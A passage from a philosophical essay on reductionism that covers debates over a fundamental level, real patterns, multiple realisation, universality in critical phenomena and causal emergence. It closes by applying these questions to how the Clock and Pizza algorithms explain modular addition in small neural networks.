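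If any rule can go on the list, the single-level view is true of every possible world and so rules nothing out. Even a world with a separate ultimate law for silver chloride would have a single level, so Perplexed is right to suspect a convention. Yudkowsky seems to want a stronger claim, since he also describes reductionism as disbelief in fundamentally complicated things. This stronger claim would exclude a basic law about planes, but scientists need evidence to find out whether the basic laws are simple.

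Yudkowsky has another argument that non-reductionism is incoherent. If human brains consist of quarks, then a reducible thing can make any prediction a person can, so no successful prediction could favour an irreducible cause. But a reducible thing can predict the behaviour of something that follows an irreducible law. For example, an ordinary computer can run the Game of Life with the extra rule about bars, although nothing in its chips follows that rule. He also says that his argument assumes the ordinary view of physics and the brain, so it can't be an independent reason to accept that view.

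TAG, a more recent commenter on *Reductionism*, denies that reductionism is a priori. TAG says scientists could reasonably believe in a layered world until about a century ago, because they had not yet explained chemistry by physics or biology by chemistry. TAG also argues that the argument from maps proves too much. Nobody can think about a plane quark by quark, so all our concepts are high-level. If that were a reason to doubt that they correspond to anything, we would have to doubt wings as well as the things we want to reject.

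### Reductionism as an ideal of explanation

The philosopher and anthropologist Ernest Gellner also thought reductionism was certain in advance, but for a different reason. In a passage from *Legitimation of Belief*, which Cosma Shalizi quotes in his online notebook under *Reductionism*, Gellner located its basis "not in the nature of things, but in our ideal of explanation". He thought that to explain something is to fit it into a structure of neutral, impersonal elements. The notebook gives the example of why chalk is white. One can explain this by describing how calcium carbonate absorbs and emits light and how cells in the eye respond, but not by saying that chalk has a white nature.

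If Gellner is right, the evidence for reductionism has to be that people who accept only reductive explanations have so often found them, when they might have failed. The fact that all the explanations they accept are reductive is not evidence, because that would be true in any world, whatever its laws.

Gellner's ideal also doesn't require a lowest level. Biologists explain why a bird's beak suits its food by variation, inheritance and different rates of survival. This explanation is fully impersonal, but it doesn't refer to particles. If Gellner's argument succeeds, it shows what people will accept as an explanation. It gives no reason to believe that explanations end at a lowest level, or that beaks are less real than quarks.

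### Is there a fundamental level?

Aaron Boyden, another of Yudkowsky's readers, asked how we know that there is a most basic level. Schaffer argued in 2003 that we have no evidence for one. Scientists once took atoms to be indivisible, then found electrons and nuclei inside them, protons and neutrons inside the nuclei, and quarks inside those, and there may always be a further level to find. Schaffer thought that if there were no most basic level, molecules, animals and planets would all be equally real.

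Callender (2001), in *Why Be a Fundamentalist*, replied to an early version of this argument. He denies that belief in a fundamental level demeans the rest of nature, and that an endless hierarchy could achieve what Schaffer wants it to. He also thinks we should not be agnostic about which of the two hypotheses is true. He seems right that we can believe in animals without believing in endless descent, since someone who thinks animals consist of indivisible particles can still think that there are animals.

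Ronny Fernandez, commenting on Yudkowsky's essay, tried to prove that there must be a bottom level. Without one, he argued, working out what happens next would be an infinite recursion that not even the universe could finish. His argument assumes that the universe has to calculate events at lower levels before anything can happen at higher ones. Even if it did, infinitely many steps can fit into a finite time. If the first step takes half a second and each later step takes half as long as the one before, they all finish within one second.

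There may be a fundamental level even if the descent to lower levels never ends. O'Conaill and Pearson (2023) define foundationalism as the claim that fundamental facts fully ground every non-fundamental fact, where one fact grounds another if the second holds in virtue of the first. The series 1, ½, ¼, ⅛ and so on has no last member, but zero lies below every number in it. Similarly, each fact in an endless chain might hold in virtue of the next one and also in virtue of some fundamental fact below the whole chain. Foundationalism could therefore be true even if physicists kept finding smaller parts for ever. Leuenberger (2023), introducing a collection of papers on these questions, treats whether foundationalism survives scrutiny as an open question.

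The meaning of "lowest" is also unclear. In *What is reductionism* (2020), the physicist Sabine Hossenfelder distinguishes taking things apart into smaller things from deriving one theory from another. A theory can be low in the order of derivation without being about small things. In *Has reductionism run its course* (2019), she observes that particle physicists who argue for a larger collider prefer examples in which the two orders coincide, such as atomic physics explaining chemistry. So even if there are smallest things, we would need a separate argument to show that every other theory follows from the theory about them. Some philosophers, known as monists, reverse the order of size and hold that the parts of the universe depend on the whole.

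### Patterns in the territory

Yudkowsky says that we use multi-level models because they save computation. Joshua Fox, commenting on the essay, replied that something in the world must make such models possible. Daniel Dennett had already developed this idea in *Real Patterns* (1991), which linked the reality of a pattern to compression, storing the same data in a shorter form.

We can describe a picture of a checkerboard by listing the colour of every dot, which is called a bit map, or by giving the size of the squares and saying that they alternate. As we add random specks, the second description needs a longer list of exceptions. Geometry Matters reproduces a test by Tyler Millhouse with six such images, each 65 kilobytes uncompressed. The clean checkerboard compresses to 1 kilobyte, the next four compress to 19, 30, 46 and 58, and the noisiest doesn't compress at all. On Dennett's criterion,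 a pattern is real if some description of the data is shorter than the bit map, whether or not anyone has found that description. A pattern can therefore be stronger or weaker, but its existence doesn't depend on who is looking.

The Game of Life is a similar case, where the saving is in prediction. A glider is a group of five cells that reappears in the same shape every four ticks, one cell further along a diagonal. To find where a lone glider will be after 400 ticks, we can divide by four and move it 100 cells along the diagonal. Applying the basic rule to every cell on a 200 by 200 grid would give the same answer, but take 16 million steps. The shortcut depends on how the cells behave, and no such shortcut would work on a grid where they flickered at random.

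Suñé and Martínez refine this account by deriving a criterion for real patterns from conditional Kolmogorov complexity, which is the length of the shortest program that produces one set of data when given another. James Ladyman and Don Ross, in *Every Thing Must Go* (2007), extend the account to everything the sciences study, and hold that what exists is relative to scale.

Compression is an imperfect model of science, however. A compressed picture lets us recover every dot, but nobody can recover the positions of the molecules in a gas from its temperature and pressure. Knowing those two numbers would hardly shorten a list of the positions. They are useful because they let us predict other large-scale quantities, such as how far a piston will move. A defender of real patterns therefore has to specify which predictions matter. People choose those according to their interests, but whether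 temperature and pressure correctly predict the piston's movement still depends on the gas.

### Untidy levels

The levels assumed so far form an orderly stack, like Oppenheim and Putnam's six. But an animal contains water, dissolved salts and bone mineral as well as cells, the level just below it. Philosophers including Angela Potochnik and Markus Eronen doubt that nature divides into general layers. Eronen prefers to talk about scale and composition, which are easier to define.

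David Chapman collects more examples in *Reductio ad reductionem*, a chapter of his online book *Meaningness*. To work out the colour of most molecules, chemists have to calculate how the electrons behave across the whole molecule rather than treat it as a collection of atoms, so they need quantum mechanics even to explain a visible property. Gold is an extreme case. Quantum mechanics without relativity predicts it would look almost like silver, and physicists get the right colour only when they allow for electrons moving at more than half the speed of light.

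Explanations can also draw on higher levels. Many reactions in living things require an enzyme. Other molecules switch the enzyme on or off, the cell regulates those molecules, and neighbouring cells send it signals. Chapman concludes that fully predicting one reaction might require a quantum simulation of the entire organism and its surroundings. He accepts that this may be possible in principle, but thinks it is irrelevant to how scientists reason.

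These cases are a problem for anyone who hopes to reduce psychology to physics one level at a time. But they are not evidence of strong emergence, because in each case scientists explain the result by what smaller things do in a particular environment. If anything, they support Yudkowsky's view, since levels with so many exceptions look more like a way for scientists to divide up their work than like divisions in nature itself.

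### Evidence that comes in pairs

Scientists collect the evidence for reductionism one pair of domains at a time, such as heat and mechanics or heredity and chemistry. Each success supports a claim of relative dependence, namely that the facts in one domain hold because of facts in another. Where the pairs connect, they form chains. But the belief in a single true level requires two more claims:

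1. The chains end in a level that depends on nothing else.
2. Only the things at that level are really part of the world.

The successes don't establish the first claim. Any finite chain of explanations has a lowest member, which may only show how far researchers have got. Even if they had explained every domain by a more basic one, it still wouldn't follow that one domain is more basic than all the rest. Similarly, every integer has a smaller one, but there is no smallest integer. In the terms of the earlier calculation, the known successes are equally probable whether there is a bottom further down or no bottom at all, so the likelihood ratio is 1.

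David Gentile defended reductionism by induction instead, in a letter to Physics Today titled *Physics, reductionism, and the real world*. Reductionism has worked whenever anyone could test it, so he inferred that it always works. He thought that doubting this was like observing only blue marbles and suggesting that marbles are "grue", meaning blue before 2006 and green afterwards. Both theories fit the data, but the "grue" theory adds a pointless exception.

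Ellis (2006), in his reply, called this induction an untestable conjecture and said that reductionism works only when we exclude the real world, since we can't use it to work out a chess player's next move or the sequence of bases in wheat DNA. The wheat example is weak, because the long history of that DNA consisted of physical events, and a complete description of them would include how the sequence arose. Ellis has a better point about testing. A boundary between simple molecules and living things would not be arbitrary in the way that the year 2006 is, so Gentile can't dismiss it as easily as grue.

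Gentile's argument also counts against a fundamental level. Nearly everything that scientists have examined closely has turned out to have parts. By his reasoning, we should infer that everything does, since an exception for the particles at the bottom looks pointless. Physicists do have a reason to make that exception, because they have looked for parts inside electrons and quarks and found none. But this evidence comes from failed searches for a further reduction, not from successful reductions, and any parts could be too small for present instruments to detect.

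The claim that only the lowest level is real needs the further premise that whatever depends on something else does not really exist. Successful reductions can't establish that premise. Suppose one person says that heat is molecular motion and is real, and another says that only molecules exist and that they make it seem as if there is heat. Both expect the same readings from every thermometer.

The premise also makes it hard to explain where maps exist. In a comment on Yudkowsky's essay, Mitchell Porter asked whether the mind of a cognitive scientist exists only in the mind of a cognitive scientist. If minds and computers are not really part of the world, nothing is left to contain the maps in which they are supposed to exist.

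### Reductionism without a bottom

A reductionist needs neither claim. She can say that in each domain that scientists have explained reductively, and probably in others, lower-level facts fix the higher-level ones, and the higher-level things are nothing over and above the lower-level ones. For example, two samples of gas that match in every molecular respect must have the same temperature. But two samples at the same temperature can have their molecules in different places, so the dependence runs in only one direction, even if there is no lowest level.

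This view is not trivial, because a vital force would refute it, and so would a large warm body whose particles did not determine its behaviour. It also fits the history of science better. The explanation of heat never depended on atoms being fundamental. A commenter on *Reductionism* noted that the statistical theory of gases hardly changed when physicists stopped treating atoms as hard balls and described them with quantum mechanics.

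Shalizi holds a similar view in his notebook entry. He respects Democritus, the ancient atomist, but thinks that kittens, forests and footballs obviously exist as well as atoms. He would explain these things piece by piece, but not use Schrödinger's equation to explain how a ball bounces off a goalpost. If that doesn't count as reductionism, he says, then neither he nor Dennett nor the biologist Richard Dawkins is a reductionist.

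Physicalism can take the same form. A physicalist can claim that non-mental facts fix the facts about minds, and that nothing mental appears at any lower level. If there is no lowest level, nobody could check them all, so physicalists would have to rely on induction. They already do so across domains, since nobody can check every domain either.

Yudkowsky can reply that he never needed the claims that cause the trouble. In *Reductive Reference*, he allows that the bottom layer may be unknown and may not consist of particle fields. He also holds that wings are real, since they exist implicitly in the physics of the plane and "Implicit existence is not the same as nonexistence." He rejects only the idea that reality contains wings as causes in addition to the quarks. In *Hand vs. Fingers*, he asks whether it is your hand that picks up a cup of water. A hand consists of fingers, a thumb and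 a palm, so if they lift the cup, the hand does too, and we have no reason to count the hand as a further cause.

This is a good reply, but it turns the single-level view into ontological reductionism, with the added assumption that there is a bottom layer. A commenter called DanielLC used the Mandelbrot set to suggest a way to drop that assumption too. To test whether a number c belongs to the set, start with zero and repeatedly square the result and add c. If the results ever exceed 2 in size, c is not in the set. For c = 1 they are 1, 2 and 5, so 1 is excluded at the third step. For c = 0.26 they grow slowly and pass 2 only at the thirtieth step, so a picture that uses ten steps includes 0.26 by mistake, while one that uses forty does not. More steps can always improve the picture, but a number is either in the set or not. DanielLC concluded that the set itself has only one level.

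The comparison shows how there can be one territory even if our maps improve for ever. But there is no most detailed picture, so the set can't be that picture. If theories relate to the world as the pictures relate to the set, none of them is the level the world has. Basil Marte, another commenter, called it a type error to ask which level the territory is on, because the territory is not a map. If so, saying that the world has a single level only means that there is a single world, which Fodor and Dennett could accept.

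## Why do higher-level explanations survive successful reductions?

People often keep using higher-level explanations after scientists have found lower-level ones. Engineers still explain a burst boiler by the temperature and pressure of the steam, although physicists have described gases as moving molecules since the nineteenth century. If the best explanation of an event is often a higher-level one, inference to the best explanation may seem to count against the reductionists who rely on it.

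### Putnam's peg

In 1958, Hilary Putnam thought it reasonable to expect that every science would reduce to microphysics. By 1975 he had become a critic of reductionism. *The Multiple Realizability Argument against Reductionism* (Sober, 1999) describes the example he used to illustrate his objection. A board has a round hole one inch across and a square hole with one-inch sides. A cubical peg with 15/16-inch sides goes through the square hole but not the round one. The explanation is that each face of the peg measures about 1.33 inches from corner to corner, too wide for the round hole, and both the peg and the board are too rigid to give way.

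Someone could instead calculate what happens when the peg and the board meet from the position of every particle in them. Putnam thought this was either no explanation or a "terrible" one, because it is full of irrelevant detail. A wooden peg and a steel peg of the same size behave the same way, although their atoms are very different. He held that a more general explanation is objectively better because scientists are looking for laws, and a general explanation brings out the relevant ones.

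Sober turns this into an argument against reductionism:

1. Higher-level sciences give good explanations that use multiply realised properties, such as being square and rigid.
2. If a property is multiply realised, a lower-level science can't explain what the higher-level science explains with it, or explains it only feebly.
3. If lower-level sciences can't explain these things well, reductionism is false.

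The conclusion concerns explanatory reductionism. Putnam's example gives no reason to doubt that the peg is an arrangement of atoms, or that the atoms determine its shape.

### Fodor's argument about laws

Putnam's example concerns a single event. Fodor (1974), in *Special Sciences*, used multiple realisation to argue that the laws of the higher-level sciences don't reduce either. His example was Gresham's law, the principle that bad money drives out good. If shops have to accept worn silver coins at the same value as new ones, people spend the worn coins and hoard the new ones.

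People can pay with strings of wampum (shell beads), with dollar bills or by signing a cheque. A physical description covering every payment would be a long list of alternatives joined by "or". Fodor required bridge laws to connect kinds with kinds, and by a kind he meant roughly a class of things that appears in a science's laws. Most classes are not kinds. No science has laws about things moved to within three miles of the Eiffel Tower, and Fodor thought the list of payments was just as unlikely to appear in a law of physics.

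A reductionist might ask why the list can't count as a kind. Fodor answered with two laws: sunlight makes green plants produce carbohydrates, and friction produces heat. Together they imply that anything that is either a sunlit green plant or a case of friction produces either carbohydrates or heat, but Fodor doubted that this is a law of nature. He admitted that one could disagree, but thought that doing so would require a new account of what a kind is.

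Much of reductionism survives this argument. Fodor defended token physicalism, the claim that every individual event any science studies is a physical event. He also argued that multiple realisation need not weaken the evidence for it. Suppose neuroscientists found that a brain event accompanied every episode of fear, but that the type of brain event varied from person to person. If they could explain why these different types had the same effects on behaviour, Fodor thought they would have as much reason to accept token physicalism as if the types had matched perfectly.

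He even gave physics a role in explaining higher-level laws. In his view, the main point of reduction is to find the physical mechanisms by which events conform to those laws, and these mechanisms also explain the exceptions. Block (1996), in *Anti-Reductionism Slaps Back*, gives an example from computing. A fault in a program explains an error on every computer that runs the program, whatever its hardware. But if an error occurs because something shook the machine, explaining it requires knowledge of the hardware.

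If economists recognised a separate kind of money for every physical form that money takes, they could avoid exceptions to their laws, but they would have no general laws about money. Fodor concluded that economics and psychology exist because the world contains regularities that physical kinds don't match, and not just because particles are too small to see.

### Kim's dilemma

Jaegwon Kim argued that multiple realisation causes more trouble for the higher-level sciences than for reductionism. Block illustrates the argument with medicine. Suppose doctors have given ibuprofen to 50,000 people with rheumatoid arthritis, and it has helped all of them. These patients also belong to the class of people who have "arthritis or lupus". The results can't support a generalisation about that whole class, because it would imply that ibuprofen helps people with lupus, and the doctors have no data on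 lupus.

Kim thought the same problem would arise for pain if very different physical states could realise it. Psychologists could then learn nothing about pain in creatures with a different physiology by studying pain in humans. Human pain might still reduce to human neuroscience, as in his species-by-species version of the identity theory, but there would be no science of pain in general.

Block replies that the physical states that can realise a mental state may have more in common than Kim supposes. According to what Block calls the Disney principle, the laws of nature limit what can do a given job. Teacups think in Walt Disney's films, but a real thinking thing needs more structure than a teacup has. Eyes, similarly, need some transparent material to let in light. Natural selection, learning and deliberate design also tend to produce similar solutions to similar problems. If evolution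 has made us anxious when we suffer sharp pains at random times, it may have done the same to other animals with different nervous systems.

This is a good reply, though Block admits that the constraints he suggests for thinking are guesses. It also helps reductionists. If a general law of psychology holds because physics and natural selection allow only certain kinds of creature, then facts outside psychology explain why it holds.

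### Too much detail or no explanation

Sober rejects the argument's second premise, that lower-level sciences can't explain what multiply realised properties explain. He thinks that telling people more than they want to know is different from failing to explain. It would be a mistake to say that a square peg doesn't go through a round hole because the peg is green, since its colour doesn't affect the result. The arrangement of its atoms does, because it makes the peg square and rigid.

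He finds a better example in medicine. Suppose cigarettes always contain one of two harmful ingredients, A and B, and half of smokers inhale each. To use invented figures, let the chance of lung cancer be 30 per cent for smokers who inhale A and 10 per cent for those who inhale B. The chance for smokers in general is then the average of the two:

Pr(cancer | smoking) = ½ × 0.3 + ½ × 0.1 = 0.2.

If a patient inhaled ingredient A, a doctor who mentions A explains the cancer more informatively than one who mentions only smoking. The two ingredients might also cause different tumours that need different treatments. Sober concludes that scientists value both breadth and depth, and that choosing between them is a matter of taste.

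Sober also doubts that lists of alternatives prevent anyone from explaining a law. Suppose scientists knew every physical form that money can take, and could show that physical laws led from each of them to the result Gresham described. Gresham's law would then have to hold, and Sober thinks it would be clear why. He adds that the list would stay mixed even if we gave it a short name, but that nobody has shown why a law can't be mixed in this way. I find this persuasive as an explanation of why the law is true, but it doesn't explain why so many different physical processes have the same outcome.

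Sober suspects that the argument from multiple realisation owes its influence to a misunderstanding of inference to the best explanation. We use this inference to decide what to believe, and the mistake is to also use it to reject things we already believe once we no longer need them to explain anything. Anti-reductionists who reason this way worry that a complete physics would make psychology and economics unnecessary, so they look for something that physics could never explain.

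An inference to the best explanation chooses between rivals, and explanations at different levels are usually not rivals. Robertson and Wilson (2024), in *Levels of Explanation*, give the example of a bushfire. If lightning started it, a discarded match probably didn't, but climate change may still have made such fires more likely, so an investigator can accept both lightning and climate change as explanations. A rival to the geometric explanation of why the peg won't go through the round hole would be that something behind the board was blocking the hole. The atomic explanation is compatible with the geometric one, so preferring geometry gives us no reason to doubt that atoms fix the peg's behaviour, and a complete physics would give us no reason to stop believing in money.

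Sober also points out that most people who use the multiple realisation argument accept that the physical facts at a given time fix all the higher-level facts at that time. This commits them to the causal completeness of physics, which he defines by the equation

Pr(later event | physical facts and higher-level facts) = Pr(later event | physical facts).

Once we know all the physical facts, learning the higher-level facts can't improve our predictions, because the physical facts already determine the higher-level ones.

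### Why do different systems behave alike?

Robert Batterman thinks the most important question is still open: why do systems that differ in their small-scale details show the same large-scale patterns? Rainbows, for example, always show the same pattern of bows, although the raindrops differ in size and shape from one shower to the next. In *Universality and RG Explanations* (2017), Batterman distinguishes explaining one rainbow, which may require facts about the drops in that shower, from explaining why all rainbows share a pattern. He argues that even if we explained every rainbow separately, we might not have explained what they have in common. *Why is there Universal Macro Behavior* starts from a 1997 passage in which Fodor raises the same problem. Fodor asks how there can be stable large-scale regularities at all, given the "buzzing, blooming confusion" of interactions at small scales.

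Physicists have a very precise example. In a sealed container of boiling water, the liquid is denser than the vapour above it. As the container gets hotter, the two densities approach each other, and at a critical temperature of 647 kelvin, under the right pressure, the difference disappears. For carbon dioxide this happens at 304 kelvin. Let ε be the distance from the critical temperature, as a fraction of the temperature. Close to the critical point,

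difference in density ∝ ε^β,

where β is a fixed number. Experimenters find that β is about 0.35 for both carbon dioxide and xenon. Moving eight times closer to the critical temperature therefore roughly halves the difference in density. In 1945, E. A. Guggenheim plotted measurements for eight fluids on a graph that allowed for their different critical temperatures and densities, and they all fell on the same curve.

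Magnets follow the same rule. An iron magnet loses its magnetisation at a critical temperature, and in a standard three-dimensional model of magnets β is about 0.32, close to the value for fluids. Physicists call this shared behaviour universality. In the two-dimensional version of the model, which represents a thin film, β is 1/8, so moving eight times closer to the critical temperature reduces the magnetisation by only about 23 per cent. β therefore depends strongly on the number of dimensions, but it stays almost the same when xenon replaces water.

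Physicists use a method called the renormalisation group to explain why different substances can share the same critical exponent, β. The method changes the scale of a description in small steps. A physicist replaces each small block of atoms with a single average, works out how the blocks affect one another, then treats the blocks as if they were the atoms and repeats the process many times. Near the critical point, a fluid contains droplets of liquid inside droplets of vapour inside larger droplets of liquid, at every size from a few molecules to the whole container, so no scale in between stands out. With each step, most differences between substances become less important, and their descriptions approach a common form. A few features, such as the number of dimensions and the symmetry of the system, keep their influence and determine β.

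Adding up coin tosses and dice throws shows how repeated averaging can remove differences. If you add the results of two coin tosses, then add two of those totals, and so on, rescaling each time to keep the spread the same, the totals approach a bell curve. The same happens with a die, even though it has six possible results instead of two. The excess kurtosis, a standard measure of the difference from a bell curve, halves with every step. After ten steps, it has gone from −2 to about −0.002 for the coin and from about −1.27 to about −0.001 for the die. Fluids near a critical point don't approach a bell curve, because their atoms influence one another in a way that coin tosses do not, but the differences between fluids shrink in a similar way.

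Batterman seems right that a separate explanation for each system isn't enough. Someone who had all of these explanations still wouldn't know which details she could change without affecting the result. In a footnote to *Should Explanations Omit the Details?*, Darren Bradley suggests a quick answer, that two systems share a pattern because one has it and so does the other. But this only restates what Batterman wants to explain.

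The explanation of universality may still be reducible. Batterman denies that the renormalisation group works by identifying properties that the different systems have in common, but Reutlinger (2016) argues in *Do Renormalization Group Explanations Conform to the Commonality Strategy?* that it does. If Reutlinger is right, physicists begin with the interactions between atoms and show that very different substances share the features that determine β. This explains a higher-level pattern by facts about the parts and their arrangement. Some philosophers object that the calculation treats a finite sample as infinite, the same idealisation that Butterfield and Batterman disagree about in the case of boiling.

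### When detail makes no difference

Stephen Yablo proposed that a cause seems to be described at the right level when it is proportional to its effect, meaning that it includes what the effect required and nothing more. In his example, a pigeon trained to peck at red things sees a scarlet card and pecks. Both "because the card was red" and "because the card was scarlet" are true, but the first seems better, since the pigeon would have pecked at any shade of red. "Because the card was coloured" would be too general, since the pigeon ignores blue cards.

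James Woodward's notion of conditional irrelevance makes this more exact. Let H be a higher-level condition, such as the card's being red, and let L be a more detailed condition compatible with H, such as its being scarlet. The details are conditionally irrelevant to an effect E if, for every such L,

Pr(E | H and L) = Pr(E | H).

Woodward has experimental changes in mind. The pigeon goes on pecking if we vary the card's shade of red, but stops if we change the card to blue.

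Conditional irrelevance means that someone who knows a certain higher-level fact can't predict a certain event any better by adding physical detail. This is compatible with causal completeness, which concerns someone who already knows all the physical facts, so both can be true of the same pigeon.

Conditional irrelevance also shows that the right level of detail is not entirely a matter of taste. In Sober's smoking example, the chance of cancer rises from 20 to 30 per cent once we learn that the smoker inhaled ingredient A, so that detail is relevant. But once we know the shapes of the peg and the holes and that everything is rigid, learning where the atoms are doesn't help us predict whether the peg will fit. The smoking example therefore doesn't show that an atomic description improves the explanation of the peg. Sober is still right that people may want to know the atomic details, and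 that these details explain why the peg is rigid.

Whether a detail matters depends on what we want to explain. If we know a gas's volume, temperature and number of molecules, the molecules' exact positions make almost no difference to the average pressure on a wall. But those positions matter a great deal if we want to explain why one speck of dust in the gas has just moved to the left.

### Is leaving out detail a virtue?

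Bradley denies that leaving out details makes explanations better. He divides an explanation into a base, which describes the circumstances, and a link, which connects them to what we want to explain. Suppose Bob coughs during a concert and annoys the conductor, as anyone's cough would have. "If anyone coughs, the conductor is annoyed" is a more informative link than "If Bob coughs, the conductor is annoyed", because it also covers other people's coughs. But "Bob coughed" is a more informative base than "someone coughed". Bradley therefore thinks the best explanation combines the detailed base with the general link.

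The best explanation of the pigeon's pecking would mention that the card is scarlet, that scarlet is a shade of red, and that the pigeon pecks at anything red. It leaves out the shade only when stating the condition for pecking, where leaving it out gives us more information. If this is right, anti-reductionists have mistaken a preference for informative explanations for a preference for higher-level ones.

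This is a helpful account of links, but Bradley's view of bases is hard to accept. He thinks that every additional truth improves the base, even that Socrates held the cup of hemlock in his left hand. He admits that this sounds wrong, and attributes this to our limited time and interest. After all, someone who believed that a god always saved right-handed drinkers would need to know which hand Socrates used. By the same standard, adding that the peg is green would improve the explanation of why it doesn't fit. Sober's distinction is more plausible. The peg's colour has no influence on whether it fits, so the explanation loses nothing if we leave it out, whereas the peg's atoms make it rigid.

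Bradley also takes no position on whether links should use higher-level or lower-level concepts. A general link for the peg has to cover every rigid material, such as wood, steel or glass. Stating it in atomic terms would require listing every rigid arrangement of atoms. His argument therefore removes one reason for preferring higher-level explanations, but it doesn't provide a lower-level explanation that is equally general.

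### Causal emergence

The neuroscientist Erik Hoel goes further in *When the Map Is Better Than the Territory*, arguing that a large-scale description of a system can contain more causal information than a complete small-scale one. He calls this causal emergence. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson examines the argument in a blog post with a partly joking title, *Higher-level causation exists (but I wish it didn’t)*.

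Imagine a system with eight possible states. If it starts in any of states 1 to 7, it moves to state 1. If it starts in state 8, it stays there. We can describe it more simply by grouping states 1 to 7 as A and calling state 8 B. The system then stays in whichever of A or B it starts in.

Hoel measures causal information by how much knowing the starting state reduces our uncertainty about the next state, assuming all starting states are equally probable. With eight equally probable starting states, the system ends in state 1 seven times out of eight. We could usually guess this without knowing where it started, so the starting state provides only about 0.54 bits of information. One bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. In the simpler description, with A and B equally probable, the starting state provides a full bit, so this description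 seems to contain more causal information.

Aaronson objects that Hoel changes the starting probabilities between the two calculations. If all eight states are equally probable, A is seven times as probable as B. The comparison gives a different result if we keep the probabilities the same.

| Starting probabilities | Information from the exact state | Information from A or B |
|---|---|---|
| 1/8 for each of the eight states | 0.54 bits | 0.54 bits |
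| 1/2 for A, shared equally among its seven states, and 1/2 for B | 1 bit | 1 bit |

Hoel compares the exact state in the top row with the simpler description in the bottom row. In each row, the two descriptions are equally informative. The exact state is always at least as informative as the simpler description, because anyone who knows the exact state can work out whether the system is in A or B.

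Hoel partly anticipates this objection. He treats the starting probabilities as an experimenter's choices, made to reveal a causal structure that already exists, and suggests that nature may sometimes supply suitable probabilities. Aaronson replies that nature could also supply many others, and that a fair comparison has to use the same probabilities at both levels. He seems right. Hoel's example is a perfect case of conditional irrelevance, because it makes no difference which of its seven states A is in. This shows that we can ignore the exact state without losing anything, but it doesn't show that the simpler description contains something extra.

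Aaronson also explains why the two sides keep misunderstanding each other. Reductionists agree that he scratched his nose because it itched, and that citing the Standard Model of particle physics would be a useless answer to someone who asked why. They deny only that this is a problem for reductionism.

### Explaining how the levels fit together

A reductionist can accept that geometry best explains why the peg doesn't go through the round hole. But geometry is a good guide to what pegs do because wood and steel keep their shape, and it doesn't explain why they keep it. Physicists explain that by the forces that hold atoms in place. As Block points out, the lower-level account also covers cases in which the peg crumbles or the board breaks, where the geometric explanation fails.

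In the other good examples too, scientists use facts about the parts to explain why a higher-level description works and where it stops working. Statistical mechanics explains why engineers can ignore the positions of molecules when they calculate the pressure in a boiler. The renormalisation group explains why xenon and carbon dioxide have the same value of β, and why a thin magnetic film has a different one.

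This supports ontological reductionism without requiring lower-level explanations to be the best explanations of particular events. If the behaviour of a peg is nothing over and above the behaviour of its atoms, we should expect facts about atoms to explain when we can treat the peg as rigid. If instead strong emergence were true, and pegs obeyed separate laws that no facts about atoms implied, it would be surprising if physicists could work out from the atoms when those laws would fail. Strong emergence is a real rival to reductionism, so this is a proper use of inference to the best explanation.

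The strength of the evidence for reductionism depends on the domain. Physicists can calculate why some materials are rigid and how fluids behave near a critical point. Gresham's law holds for many kinds of money because people prefer to keep whichever coins are worth more. This explains a fact about markets in terms of individual choices, as Oppenheim and Putnam hoped, but it still relies on beliefs and desires. Nobody has explained from physics, or even from neuroscience, why people whose brains differ in countless details all hoard the better coins. A reductionist may expect such an explanation, but she can't count it as evidence until someone finds it.

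## Is there a right level at which to explain a neural network?

A neural network is a computer program made of many simple units arranged in layers. Each unit multiplies the numbers it receives by stored numbers called weights, adds up the results and applies a simple rule, such as replacing a negative total with zero. The number it passes on is its activation. During training, the weights change in small steps that reduce the network's errors, so nobody chooses their final values. Researchers can read every weight and activation in a network, whereas neuroscientists can't record everything that happens in a brain. *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (Simon, Kunin and colleagues, 2026) concludes that networks are hard to understand because they are complex, not because anything about them is hidden.

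Neural networks are an unusually clean test case for explanatory reductionism because hardly anyone thinks that a network's computation involves anything beyond its numbers, so ontological reductionism is not in dispute. Anyone who has the weights can calculate the output for any input, and no higher-level fact could improve on that calculation. But GPT-2 Small, a language model from 2019, has more than a hundred million weights, and someone who read them all would still have little idea why the model completes a sentence as it does.

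### One sum at several levels

Researchers have proposed several levels between the weights and the behaviour. Kowalska and Kwaśnicka (2025), in *Unboxing the Black Box*, define a feature as an interpretable property that a network encodes. Formally, a feature is a direction in the space of activations, or a pattern across many units. A circuit is a set of features, linked by weights, that carries out a task. The table applies the main proposed levels to a small network that adds numbers on a clock face with 59 hours.

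| Level | What a researcher describes | Example from the 59-hour clock |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | Every stored number | A long list of decimals |
| Neurons | What makes one unit respond | A unit responds to a number and to those 4 above and below it |
| Features | Patterns across many units | The position of a number on a circle |
| Circuits | Features and the weights that link them | The parts that combine two positions |
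| Algorithm | The steps of the calculation | Averaging two positions |
| Training dynamics | How the weights came to have their values | Why training led to averaging |
| Behaviour | Inputs and outputs | 40 + 30 gives 11 |

On an ordinary clock, 8 + 9 gives 5. *The Clock and the Pizza* (2023) describes two algorithms that networks use to do sums of this kind. Both start by placing the numbers on a circle, with 8 at 240 degrees and 9 at 270. The Clock algorithm adds the angles to get 510 degrees, which is one full turn plus 150, the position of 5. This requires the network to multiply activations, because cos(x + y) = cos x cos y − sin x sin y.

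The Pizza algorithm averages the two positions instead. The midpoint between 8 and 9 lies inside the circle, in the direction of half past eight. The midpoint between 7 and 10 lies in the same direction, and that between 2 and 3 lies in the opposite one. All the pairs that add up to 5 have midpoints on a single line through the centre, and each of the other eleven answers has its own line, so the network only has to identify the line. It can do this with absolute values, which are easy to build from units that output zero when their total is negative.

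The two algorithms should behave slightly differently. The midpoint between 8 and 9 is 97 per cent of the way from the centre to the rim, but the midpoint between 11 and 6 is only 26 per cent of the way. A Pizza network that relied on this circle alone should therefore favour the right answer less strongly for 11 + 6 than for 8 + 9, while a Clock network should favour it equally strongly for both.

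*Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) reports that, at a more abstract level, Clock and Pizza networks use the same algorithm, an approximate version of the Chinese remainder theorem. The exact theorem lets us identify a number from its remainders. For example, 5 is the only number below 12 that leaves a remainder of 2 when divided by 3 and 1 when divided by 4. In one Pizza network for the 59-hour clock, the response of one group of neurons repeats about every 3.93 numbers, so the group roughly registers the remainder on division by 4. Other groups have other periods, and together the groups single out one answer.

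We need the Pizza algorithm to explain why 11 + 6 gives a weaker result than 8 + 9, but the more abstract algorithm to explain what different adding networks have in common. Batterman wanted the second kind of explanation for what xenon and carbon dioxide have in common near their critical points. The two explanations of the networks are compatible, so this case gives no reason to call either level the right one.

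### Do sparse autoencoders find the natural units?

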